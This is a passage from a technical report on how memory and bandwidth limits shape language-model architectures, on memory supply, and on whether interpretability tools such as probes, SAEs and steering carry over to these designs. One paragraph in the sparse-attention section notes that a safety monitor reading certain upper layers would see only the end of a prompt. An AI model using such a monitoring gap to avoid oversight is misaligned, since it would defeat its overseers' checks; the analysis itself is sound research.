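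The main savings in DeepSeek's V3 have little to do with the H800's slower links between chips. V3's compressed cache saves memory, its 8-bit training saves arithmetic, and its drafted tokens make better use of each memory read. These features would have helped on an H100 too, since it has the same memory and arithmetic speed as an H800. Mixture of experts adds traffic between chips, so slower links should have made it less attractive, but DeepSeek used it anyway. Google researchers had also trained a mixture-of-experts model with more than a trillion weights by 2021, before any export limits.

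Labs with full-specification chips have mostly moved in the same direction. Nvidia has unrestricted access to its own best chips, but its researchers still developed LatentMoE to reduce traffic between experts. The next table uses configurations that Chen and colleagues collected for hybrid models.

| Model | Developer | Layers with attention over the whole input | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
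| MiniMax-Text-01 | MiniMax, China | 10 | 41 GB |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Alibaba, China | 12 | 25 GB |
| Kimi Linear 48B | Moonshot, China | 7 | about 7 GB |
| Nemotron-H-56B | Nvidia, US | 10 | 41 GB |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | IBM, US | 4 | 16 GB |
| Phi-4-mini-flash | Microsoft, US | 1 | 5 GB |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 70B, with full attention in all 80 layers, would need 328 GB. The Chinese and American hybrids overlap so much that export limits are very unlikely to be the reason for the design. The limits may still have affected the timing, since a company with plenty of chips can wait longer to change designs. Meta, which had thousands of full-specification H100s, kept Llama 3.1 dense in 2024 for stable training and switched to mixture of experts with Llama 4 in 2025.

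The experiment is flawed because the rules also reduced the number of chips Chinese companies could buy, which gives them a reason to save every resource, including those Nvidia didn't cut. Some companies also held older stock or rented chips abroad. The H20 would be a more revealing case because it reverses the usual balance between arithmetic and bandwidth. It needs only about 37 tokens per read of the weights to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with nearly 300 for an H100. A lab that depended on it would gain less from saving bandwidth and more from saving arithmetic, for instance when reading long inputs. Zhao and colleagues discuss a model trained on H800s, so their account cannot show whether designers responded to that reversal.

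### A count of 140 designs

Chen and colleagues gathered 140 models released between July 2023 and May 2026 and recorded the share of each model's layers that can attend to the whole input. This share is 1 for an ordinary transformer and 0 for a model with only recurrent or sliding-window layers. About 90% of the values come from a configuration file or an explicit statement in a paper.

Sixty-one of the models lie in between, with a median share of one sixth. Of these, 57% have a share between one twelfth and one quarter, 3.4 times as many as if the shares were spread evenly across the scale. Five of the six hybrids from 2026 have a share of exactly one quarter.

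The concentration is weaker against a fairer baseline. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the range after looking at the data. If designers are as likely to pick a share between 1/32 and 1/16 as one between 1/4 and 1/2, the factor drops from 3.4 to 1.45. When the researchers also allow for families of related models, plausible values for the factor run from 1.03 to 1.87, where 1 means no concentration.

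They call convergence a conjecture and describe the census as only "consistent with" it. They hypothesize that hybrids can do things that neither pure design can, but acknowledge that the census would look the same if hybrids were merely cheaper to serve at equal ability. This alternative is close to the hardware explanation because serving cost depends heavily on memory.

It also misses the other main way of saving memory traffic. DeepSeek-V3 counts as 1 despite its compressed cache, and M3 would too if all its layers can select from the whole input, even if each reads little of it. More than half the models in the census are not hybrids. If the field is converging, it is on reading less data about earlier tokens for each new one, and hybrids are one of several ways to do that.

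### Quality, imitation and habit

Quality explains the rejections better than hardware does. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the purely recurrent xLSTM-7B scored about 20 on RULER at around 130,000 tokens, while the similar-sized Llama 3.1 8B scored 77. If memory traffic alone decided which design wins, purely recurrent models would dominate long inputs. Among the designs that pass this kind of test, quality differences are often small, so price has more influence.

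Imitation could produce clustering even if the copied design had no special merit. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that once researchers see a class of models as promising, they tune it and build on it more, which improves its results and seems to confirm their original judgement. Labs that publish borrow from each other. Moonshot's Kimi K3 combines DeepSeek's compressed cache with Nvidia's LatentMoE, and Lai and colleagues position their method against earlier ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Chen and colleagues got the same result when they grouped models by organisation, but that does not control for copying between organisations.

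The choice of full attention for exactly one quarter of layers looks partly like habit. In Moonshot's small test, quality was almost the same with one, three or seven linear layers per full-attention layer, and higher ratios are cheaper to serve. Several teams still settled on three to one. Imitation explains the shared ratio well, but not why anyone wanted fewer full-attention layers in the first place.

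Hooker treats hardware and software as parts of one lottery, but they cause very different delays. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, whereas MiniMax's list of software obstacles was largely out of date within a year. An idea that loses because of missing software may return quickly, as recurrence and sparse attention have, while one that needs a different chip may wait several product generations.

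### The models nobody can inspect

All of this evidence comes from companies that publish their designs, and the leading closed labs mostly don't. OpenAI withheld the architecture and size of GPT-4 when it released the model in 2023, and Anthropic has not published the architecture of its Claude models. Google has said that some Gemini models are mixtures of experts but has given few details. Open-weight releases such as GPT-OSS and Gemma show what OpenAI and Google consider practical for others to run, which may differ from what they run themselves.

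The missing models could shift the conclusion either way. Developers of open models want them to run on common GPUs with common serving software, which makes their designs more similar. Closed labs can write their own software, and Google also designs its own chips, so these companies can adopt unusual architectures more easily. But they also serve far more users, so they gain more from each byte saved.

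One prediction may test the census better than adding more open models to it. In July 2026 Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion weights, without disclosing its attention layout. Without knowing the layout, Chen and colleagues recorded a forecast that fewer than half of the model's layers, and most likely about a quarter, attend to the whole input. A model with only recurrent layers or sliding windows would prove them wrong at the largest scale. A correct forecast would support the pattern, since they could not have chosen the range to fit the answer, but it would not show whether Alibaba chose the design for its quality, cost or familiarity.

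## Will the limits on memory and links last?

Designs that reduce memory traffic keep their advantage only while that traffic is a bottleneck, which it probably will be until about 2030. Memory makers expect a shortage until then. Much of the bandwidth problem also comes from the short edge of a chip, which building more factories won't change. Engineers have proposed several remedies, but each mainly improves only one or two of bandwidth, capacity and delay. A successful remedy would therefore change which designs work best, but the remaining limits would still constrain them.

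### Supply and price

Three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK hynix expects memory to stay short through 2030 and has signed long-term contracts for just over half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. On a call with investors, its managers described output as effectively sold out through 2029 and said customers want more than twice what the company can supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). That claim includes orders still under negotiation. Samsung has sold all its 2027 HBM at its target prices, according to *三星2027年HBM产能售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应仍将紧张* (凤凰网, 2026).

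Memory makers profit from talk of scarcity, but SK hynix's contracts include deposits, and new plants take years to build. The main uncertainty is demand. Ganglani reports that SK hynix's shares have fallen by just over half since mid-2026, partly because investors fear that AI spending will slow. A slump in spending would make memory cheaper but wouldn't change how much bandwidth fits along the edge of a chip.

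Prices have risen for both fast and ordinary memory. Ma and Patterson found that HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. The price of ordinary DDR4 memory roughly halved between 2022 and 2025 but has since risen. Tom's Hardware puts the rise in contract prices for conventional memory at 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, 58 to 63% in the second and 13 to 18% in the third. Together, these increases multiply the price by about 3.5 in nine months. This makes it more expensive to store paused conversations and Engram's lookup tables in ordinary memory, though Ma and Patterson expect its price to resume its long decline.

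### Shorter stacks and a smaller rack

Memory capacity per chip has almost stopped growing. HBM per GPU rose only about 3% from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin (Elmeleegy of Nvidia, 2026, *More Performance From Every Byte*). Nvidia showed the next chip, Rubin Ultra, with 1 TB, but by August it was reportedly testing versions with 192 or 256 GB (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*). A month later, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) described a move from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of 8.

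Shorter stacks make sense in a shortage because a stack's bandwidth depends on its interface, not its height. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) points out that four dies already deliver the full bandwidth of an HBM4 stack, and further dies add only capacity. A buyer with 48 dies can build four stacks of 12 or six stacks of 8. Both hold the same amount of data, but the six stacks read it 1.5 times as fast. Larger dies can make up for much of the capacity lost per stack, since 8 dies of 4 GB hold 32 GB and 12 dies of 3 GB hold 36 GB. The shortage is therefore reducing capacity per chip more than bandwidth.

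In October 2026 Nvidia also lowered its bandwidth targets for Rubin's memory and links, according to Amir (2026), *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. If memory bandwidth fell from the original 22 TB per second to 20, about 440 tokens would have to share each read of the weights instead of 400. For links, Nvidia had listed 260 TB per second across a rack of 72 GPUs. Kyber, a larger rack with 144 GPUs, has reportedly been delayed to 2028 because of problems with a circuit board, according to James (2026), *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*. Nvidia says its roadmap is intact. If the delay is real, mixture-of-experts models will have to keep their traffic within 72 GPUs for longer.

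The most dependable remedy is the next generation of HBM. An HBM4 stack moves 1.6 times as much data per second as an HBM3E stack. SK hynix expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in sales in the last quarter of 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Customers already have samples of its successor, HBM4E. But HBM bandwidth is still growing more slowly than arithmetic speed, and each stack takes up space along the chip's edge.

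### Arithmetic next to the memory

Stacking memory on the processor avoids the limit set by the length of the chip's edge, because the wires run vertically through the silicon and can use the chip's whole area. Ma and Patterson describe two versions. Putting arithmetic circuits in the bottom die of an ordinary HBM stack leaves the bandwidth unchanged and cuts power by a factor of two to three. A custom stack with denser wiring also raises the bandwidth.

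Yoon and colleagues, most of whom work at SK hynix, propose replacing the central GPU with 16 HBM stacks that each have their own processors. Together the stacks would read 44 TB per second, twice Rubin's original target. In simulations, the device decoded up to 4.65 times as fast as other advanced accelerators. The design has not been built, and SK hynix sells the memory it would use. It handles only decode, so other chips would have to do the prefill. Heat is the main drawback of stacking in general, because a stack has less surface to cool.

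Their measurements also show that an H100 GPU's matrix units were less than 16% busy in the expert layers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a mixture-of-experts model, until each expert received enough tokens.

Some researchers would go further and put processors inside the memory dies. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, compared with 2 to 5 times for processors on a separate die nearby. But software would have to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need each other's data. With separate dies, the pieces can be about 16 to 32 GB.

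### Flash and shared pools

High-bandwidth flash stacks the kind of memory used in solid-state drives and gives it a fast interface. The fastest planned grade holds 512 GB and reads 3.07 TB per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *High Bandwidth Flash promises massive bandwidth and capacity* (2026). It should hold 8 to 16 times as much as HBM at about the same cost. There is no date for that grade. SK hynix lists flash among its medium- to long-term plans, according to 杨's *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (2026).

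OXMIQ Labs, which designs GPUs, modelled a 72-GPU rack running Kimi K2 with each type of memory, at equal cost and power.

| | HBM only | Flash only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 20.7 TB | 294.9 TB | 89.3 TB |
| Bandwidth | 1,584 TB/s | 922 TB/s | 279 to 1,418 TB/s |
| GPUs per copy of the model | 8 | 1 | |

With one copy per GPU, tokens would no longer have to travel between chips to reach their experts. But the comparison probably overstates flash's advantage. K2's weights take about half a terabyte at 4 bits each, which two GPUs could hold, so most of the memory in the group of eight is presumably for KV caches. Flash wears out with repeated writing, and Ma and Patterson consider it unsuitable for a cache that changes with every token. It also takes microseconds to start a read, compared with at most about 100 nanoseconds for HBM. Flash is much better suited to weights, which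 don't change while the model is in use.

Shared pools put memory in a separate box that many servers can reach. *Memory bottlenecks in AI* (Anthony, 2026) describes one from Penguin Solutions that holds 16 TB and connects to GPUs tens of metres away over optical links from Marvell. Marvell says optics can cut the energy of moving data to a quarter of what copper needs. Both companies are describing their own products. Distance also adds delay, because light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through a metre of fibre. A 30-metre link therefore adds about 300 nanoseconds to the round trip of every request. That hardly matters when a server fetches a paused conversation in one large block, but it matters a lot for small, frequent reads.

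A pool also can't deliver data faster than the links into each GPU allow. Elmeleegy argues similarly that extra HBM capacity is useless once bandwidth can't serve more users quickly. Nvidia has reason to say so while memory is scarce, but the arithmetic supports the claim when every user's cache has to be read for every token. The argument is weaker for data the model rarely reads, such as idle experts and lookup tables.

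### Delay between chips

Faster links make delay more important. Zhao and colleagues' limit of about 1,200 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 inside a Blackwell rack counts only transfer time, which is 6.7 microseconds for each of the 122 rounds of communication per token. If every round also had a delay of 1 microsecond, the limit would fall to about 1,070 tokens per second, and with a delay of 5 microseconds, to about 700. Compressing the vectors, as LatentMoE does, shortens the transfer time but not the delay, so very fast decoding would favour models with fewer layers, which need fewer rounds.

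Ma and Patterson suggest research into networks with fewer hops between chips, switches that combine partial results in transit, and software that substitutes an earlier result when a message arrives late. A network with fewer hops may have less bandwidth, and substituting earlier results would make the model's output depend slightly on network conditions.

### Chips that keep the weights on board

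Groq and Cerebras designed chips that hold weights in on-chip memory. Nvidia now includes a Groq chip in its Rubin platform, and Hashrate Index lists that chip with about 500 MB of memory and 80 TB per second of bandwidth. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer and specifies 44 GB of memory and 21,000 TB per second of bandwidth. Dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the time a chip needs to read everything it holds.

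| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest planned flash stack | 512 GB | 3.07 TB/s | 167 ms |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms |
| Rubin, original target | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 13 ms |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 80 TB/s | 0.006 ms |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 ms |

To serve a user 100 tokens per second, a chip has 10 milliseconds per token. In that time the flash stack can deliver 6% of its contents, so it suits a model that leaves most of its weights unused for each token. The Groq chip could read its contents 1,600 times, so it suits models that use every weight, preferably more than once, such as dense and looped models. Experts and lookup tables waste space on such a chip because they are idle most of the time. Kimi K3's 1.4 TB of weights would fill 2,800 Groq chips or 32 Cerebras wafers, compared with five Rubin GPUs.

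The cache also has to fit in memory, which favours small cache entries and, for long inputs, recurrent layers. Sparse attention helps less because it keeps the whole cache in memory. Cerebras's wafer performs only about 6 operations for each byte it can read, compared with 295 for an H100, so it has little spare arithmetic capacity for drafting or diffusion.

The models these companies have served only partly fit this. In 2025 Groq offered Kimi K2, and Cerebras offered Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion weights, both mixture-of-experts models. Customers wanted the best open models, and most of those were built for GPUs. Mixture of experts also saves arithmetic, which is the scarcer resource on these chips once the weights fit. Both companies had also used speculative decoding with a 70-billion-weight Llama model in 2024, probably because each request to a large model passes through many chips in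 sequence, and with few users most of those chips are idle at any moment.

A model made for such a chip is better evidence. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its coding model that runs on Cerebras hardware and accepts 128,000 tokens. Its small size and modest input length are what one would expect on a chip with limited memory, although OpenAI has not published the architecture.

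Ma and Patterson note that both companies had to add external memory as language models outgrew the memory on their chips. Nvidia's platform assigns different phases of the work to different chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* explains. Combining chips this way reduces the need to design a model around any one of them.

### Which preferences would survive

The next table gives estimates of how three of these changes would affect the case for each design. The estimates assume that stacked memory has modest arithmetic capacity, as in Yoon and colleagues' proposal, and that on-chip systems have no external memory.

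| Design | Memory stacked on logic | High-bandwidth flash | On-chip memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | holds | stronger | weaker |
| Lookup tables | holds | stronger | reverses |
| Smaller cache entries | holds | holds | stronger |
| Sparse attention | weaker | holds | weaker |
| Recurrent layers | weaker | holds | stronger for long inputs |
| Drafting and diffusion | reverses | stronger | weaker |
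| Looped layers | holds | reverses | stronger |

Shrinking the cache is the safest choice, since no change in the table makes it less useful. Two of the changes would weaken the case for sparse attention but not eliminate it. Sparse attention also cuts the arithmetic needed to read a long input, so plentiful bandwidth alone would not bring back full attention at a million tokens.

Drafting and diffusion are the most vulnerable to a change in hardware because they rely on arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle, and a chip built for decode would have few of those. The risk matters less for drafting, because an operator can switch it off without changing the main model, while a company that had trained a diffusion model would have to replace it. Looping is useful when memory capacity is scarce, so it would lose the most from a move to flash, which adds capacity, and gain the most from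 a move to on-chip memory, which reduces it.

Faster links would mainly help mixture of experts, whose largest overhead is traffic between chips, but would do little for training across distant sites. The optical products described above reach tens of metres, while data centres in different regions share links thousands of times slower than those inside a rack. Training methods in which sites rarely merge their work would therefore keep their advantage under every change considered here.

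## Do interpretability methods carry over to the favoured designs?

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal numbers to find out how it produces its output. They developed most of their current tools on dense transformers with full attention. Designs that save memory traffic change where a model keeps information and how that information moves between layers. In small tests, tools that read the vectors passed between layers mostly still work. Tools that rely on attention weights, or on a single running vector per token, need changes. Most of the evidence comes from small models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

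### The tools and what they assume

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text, such as whether a word is a verb, from a model's internal vectors. A steering vector is a direction they add to those vectors to change the model's behaviour as it runs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary of thousands of entries. Ideally each entry, called a feature, stands for one concept, unlike most single neurons.

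The logit lens applies the model's final step, which scores the vocabulary, to a vector from a middle layer. This shows which token the model would predict at that depth. *MicroLens* (2026) lists refinements such as the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. In activation patching, researchers replace one internal vector with its counterpart from another prompt and measure how the output changes. Circuit tracing builds a graph of which features cause which others on the way to an answer.

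These tools depend on three properties of the standard transformer. First, each layer adds its output to one residual stream, so a token's vector is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls this additive structure critical because it lets researchers split a vector into contributions from individual components. Second, attention weights show how much each token draws on every earlier one. Third, all the weights take part in processing every token, so researchers can observe any neuron on any text. The second property was already in dispute before the new designs appeared. Barez and colleagues recount a debate around 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour at all.

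### Recurrent layers

A recurrent layer compresses earlier tokens into a state of fixed size, so it has no attention weights to show where information came from. But it still writes its output to the residual stream, where researchers can apply the usual tools. Researchers have also been interpreting recurrent networks since at least 2015, when Andrej Karpathy and colleagues found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, line lengths and brackets.

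In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture, learns the same concepts as a transformer. They ran Mamba-130m and a transformer, Pythia-70m, on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, took vectors from the middle layer of each, and used an SAE to split each model's vectors into features. They then matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. They classed 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned.

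That percentage is much weaker evidence than it sounds. "Aligned" meant a score above 0.35, a threshold that Nagaraj and colleagues set after seeing scores that ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. Two equally common features that score 0.35 share only about half their tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no chance baseline, and two unrelated features that were each active on 52% of tokens would also score 0.35.

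The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia, which gave each Mamba feature more chances of a match. The size difference may also explain the main example of a difference between the models. One Mamba feature responded to timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses and some hyphens, while its Pythia counterpart responded only to the timestamps. Each feature in a smaller dictionary has to cover more, whatever the architecture. Nagaraj and colleagues' conclusion may still be right, because they cite a separate comparison of Mamba and Pythia, based on correlations, that also found broad agreement.

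In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) cite 2024 work by Paulo and colleagues that applied the tuned lens and a standard steering method to Mamba. They also introduce a method that finds a layer where information seems to pass through a narrow channel, then multiplies the activations there by 2 or 5 while the model runs. They tuned the multipliers on general text, not on the benchmarks, and scores rose by 8.27% on average across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. In Mamba-130M, though, the method selected 668 of 768 subspaces, so it amplified most of the layer. The experiment shows that researchers can intervene usefully in a recurrent model, but not that they can switch a single behaviour on or off.

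Neither study examines what the model stores in its recurrent state. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) does so for Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Alibaba's hybrid Qwen3.5 models. An ordinary SAE would treat the state as a list of 16,384 numbers, and its dictionary entries could not replace one token's write, which is a key multiplied by a value. WriteSAE's entries have that same form and need only 256 numbers each.

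Young replaced individual writes to the state of Qwen3.5-0.8B with the matching dictionary entry, let the model continue and compared its output probabilities with those of the unmodified model. Using the entry gave a closer match than deleting the write at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million weights, the figure was 88.1%. Doing better than deletion is a weak test, however. At the median, the error with the entry was 37% of the error with deletion in layer 9, but more than 70% in layers 1 and 17.

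The recurrence also makes some effects easy to predict. If a researcher adds a small entry made of two vectors, v and w, to the state, the score of a candidate token later changes by about:

G · (w · q) · (v · u)

G is the fraction of the state that the forget gates have let through since the edit, q is the later token's query, and u is the candidate token's row in the output matrix. For eight features that Young tested, this formula explained 98% of the variation in the measured changes. Young then used the formula to steer the model. Writing a chosen direction into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal strength, increased the share of continuations containing the target tokens from a third to all of them.

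The method has not scaled well so far. In Qwen3.5-4B, the replacement test did no better than chance. The cosine similarity between dictionary entries and the model's real writes (1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.26 in the 0.8-billion-weight model to 0.15 at 4 billion and 0.085 at 27 billion. It was 0.18 for RWKV-7 and 0.06 for Mamba-2. Retraining the SAE from a different random start reproduced fewer than 1% of the individual entries. Young also analysed the state of only one attention head at a time, and Kimi K3 has thousands of heads.

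### Sparse attention

Sparse attention still produces attention weights, but only for the entries that the indexer selects. A token without a weight may have been irrelevant, or the indexer may have missed it, so researchers have to inspect the indexer's scores to find out. The weights can also be coarser. DeepSeek-V4 merges neighbouring tokens into shared entries, so its long-range weights don't correspond to individual tokens. Because selection is all or nothing, a small patch to one token's vector can push another token out of the selection and change the output abruptly. However, researchers can rule out direct influence in a given layer from any token outside the selection and the recent window.

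The upper 20 layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash process only the last 128 input tokens, so they hold no vectors for earlier input that a probe or lens could read. A safety monitor that reads one of these layers would cover only the end of a prompt, although it would still cover every token the model writes. These effects are deductions from the published layouts, because none of the studies cited for the other designs tests the tools on sparse attention.

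### Experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron inside an expert is active only for tokens that the router sends there, so a probe or SAE for that expert receives activations from only a small part of the text. A steering vector can also change which experts later layers use. Routing might also help, because an expert that handles a narrow range of tokens may be easier to describe.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared experts with dense feed-forward layers in 12 models. They trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons to detect 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, the model has stored that concept cleanly. Probes on experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while probes on dense layers needed more. OLMoE, with 1 billion active weights, beat the dense OLMo model with 7 billion.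 Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, did worse than models that use a smaller share.

The comparison favours the experts in two ways. Each expert's probe was given only tokens the router had already sent to that expert, so the router had done part of the sorting, as Herbst and colleagues acknowledge. They also kept only the best layer or expert for each concept, which gives 128 chances to find a good probe in a layer with 128 experts, against one in a dense layer. The samples are also small. If the router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts and the 5,000 tokens per concept spread evenly, each expert receives about 310, with about 80 of those for testing, so some of the best scores are probably luck. The result supports the claim that some expert represents each concept cleanly, but is weaker evidence about the typical expert.

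Other evidence is mixed. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that, in toy models, experts that represented more features cleanly were used less on arbitrary input but much more when those features were present. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) cites work by Guo and colleagues which found that the active units in mixture-of-experts models still respond to several unrelated concepts.

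Herbst and colleagues propose treating a whole expert as the unit to explain. They had a language model label hundreds of experts and found that most perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than covering a broad subject like biology. This takes less compute than training an SAE for every layer, but large models have many experts (14,848 in DeepSeek-V3).

### Hyper-connections

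Mixture-of-experts layers and sparse attention leave the residual stream intact, but two newer designs replace it: hyper-connections in DeepSeek-V4 and attention residuals in Kimi K3. Neither reduces memory traffic. Developers adopt them because they improve training, and hardware's main effect is to limit the form they take. *mHC*, DeepSeek's paper on hyper-connections, says in its abstract that the original version adds considerable memory access.

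With hyper-connections, each token has several running vectors, usually four, instead of one. Attention and the feed-forward part each count as a separate sublayer, and each sublayer does the following:

1. It reads a weighted mix of the four streams.
2. It runs its usual computation once, on that mix.
3. It adds the result back to the four streams in different proportions.
4. It blends the streams' old contents with one another, using a four-by-four matrix called the mixer.

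With the streams stacked as the rows of X, the read weights in r, the write weights in w and the mixer M, the update is:

Xₗ₊₁ = M · Xₗ + wᵀ · F(r · Xₗ)

F is the sublayer's computation, and r, w and M all vary with the token. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual update.

The mixers multiply together as a vector moves through the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 86 sublayers, so if each mixer enlarged the streams by 10%, the streams would grow about 3,600-fold. Xie and colleagues (2025) prevent this in their manifold-constrained version, mHC, by requiring every entry of M to be zero or positive and every row and column to sum to one. Products of such matrices have the same property, so they cannot amplify the streams.

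The rule about columns also helps interpretability. Mixing moves content between streams but leaves their total unchanged, so the sum of the four streams changes only when a sublayer writes to it, as in an ordinary residual stream. A researcher could probe that sum with existing tools. But the sublayers read unequal mixes of the streams, so the sum may differ from what any of them receives.

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream. They trained an mHC model with 781 million weights, set pairs of its streams to zero and then restored one stream from each pair. When they removed streams 0 and 1, restoring stream 0 undid 84% of the damage to the model's output probabilities, while restoring stream 1 undid 59%. Streams with similar contents were not always interchangeable. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections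 for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) adapts the logit lens by applying it to each stream separately.

Results from small models suggest that researchers might need to study only one stream. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) trained crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct all the streams from one shared set of features, on models with 120 and 360 million weights. They assigned each feature to the stream where it was strongest, and from the fifth layer on, most features belonged to the same stream.

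That shortcut fails at the scale of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a typical sublayer uses about two of the four streams, but which streams it uses depends on the layer's depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominate 32 of the 44 read operations in the first 22 layers, while streams 2 and 3 dominate 36 of the 42 after that. A researcher who followed only streams 0 and 1 would miss most of what the later layers read.

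Their other results are more encouraging. The table shows how much each change to the model raised perplexity on web text.

| Change to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 41% |
| Same average mixer for every token, layers 0–21 | 0.2% |
| Only the three largest read or write weights | at most 2.7% |
| Only the two largest read or write weights | 12–14% |

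The streams mix mainly in the first half of the model, and the mixing there barely depends on the token. Researchers could therefore treat the four streams as one long vector that passes through a few fixed matrices, and most tools could handle that. Zhao, Li and colleagues did not test this with probes, steering vectors or SAEs. Their transfer study is the only one of these on a model of this size, and it does not examine the model's sparse attention.

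### Attention residuals

*Attention Residuals* (2026), by Moonshot's Kimi team, compares the ordinary residual stream to an old recurrent network. Both compress everything so far into one vector, the network over tokens and the stream over layers. Later layers then can't retrieve one early output on its own, and they have to produce ever larger outputs to have an effect on the growing sum. The Kimi team's remedy is attention over layers. With v₀ as the token's starting vector, vᵢ as the output of sublayer i, and w as a list of numbers that the model learns for the sublayer doing the reading:

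input = Σ αᵢ · vᵢ, where α = softmax(w · norm(vᵢ))

Norm rescales each output so that large ones don't dominate. In an ordinary transformer, every α would be 1.

This requires the model to keep every earlier output. In large training runs, engineers often place different groups of layers on different chips, and each group would have to send all the earlier outputs to the next. The Kimi team considers this traffic the main overhead and expects faster links to make the full version practical eventually. Until then, the model adds up outputs within blocks of sublayers and attends only to the block totals. With 64 sublayers in eight blocks, a chip sends at most 9 vectors per token instead of 65. The block version matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. Raschka puts its overhead in K3 at about 4% in training and 2% in inference.

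The clearest change for interpretability is in steering. When researchers add a vector to the residual stream at one layer of an ordinary transformer, it stays in the sum for every later layer. With attention residuals, the model rebuilds each sublayer's input from stored outputs, so a vector added to one sublayer's input affects later sublayers only through that sublayer's output. To make the vector last, researchers have to add it to a stored block total, which each later sublayer weights differently.

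The weights look useful because they appear to show directly which earlier layers each sublayer relies on. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether they do, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters that had to look up values in a short list. Javadov blocked one source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer. The table gives the results for the feed-forward sublayers.

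| Source | Average weight | Fall when blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Token's starting vector | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Previous block | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.60 | 1.25 |

The starting vector had less than half the weight of the current block but five times the effect. Javadov also loaded an ordinary transformer into the same software. The weights it displayed followed a fixed formula and carried no information about the text. The weights are therefore a guide to which interventions to try, much like attention weights over tokens. The evidence comes from one small model on one artificial task, in which the model answered only 54% of four-choice questions correctly.

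### Models made sparse on purpose

Some researchers build models that are easier to interpret from the start. Korznikov and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues, who trained weight-sparse transformers, which keep most weights at zero so that the circuits behind a behaviour are small enough to inspect. Korznikov and colleagues instead limited how many neurons are active. Their five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer but keeps only the eight most active for each token.

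To score the neurons, a language model described what activated each one and then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The sparse model scored 0.866, a dense model with the same loss scored 0.605, and guessing would score 0.5. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for its predicted token.

The model's true units are known, so it can also be used to test interpretability tools. An SAE with the right dictionary size recovered the neurons' output vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to imitate the whole layer instead of reconstructing its output, reached 0.709. Using SAEs to compare architectures may therefore partly measure the SAEs' errors.

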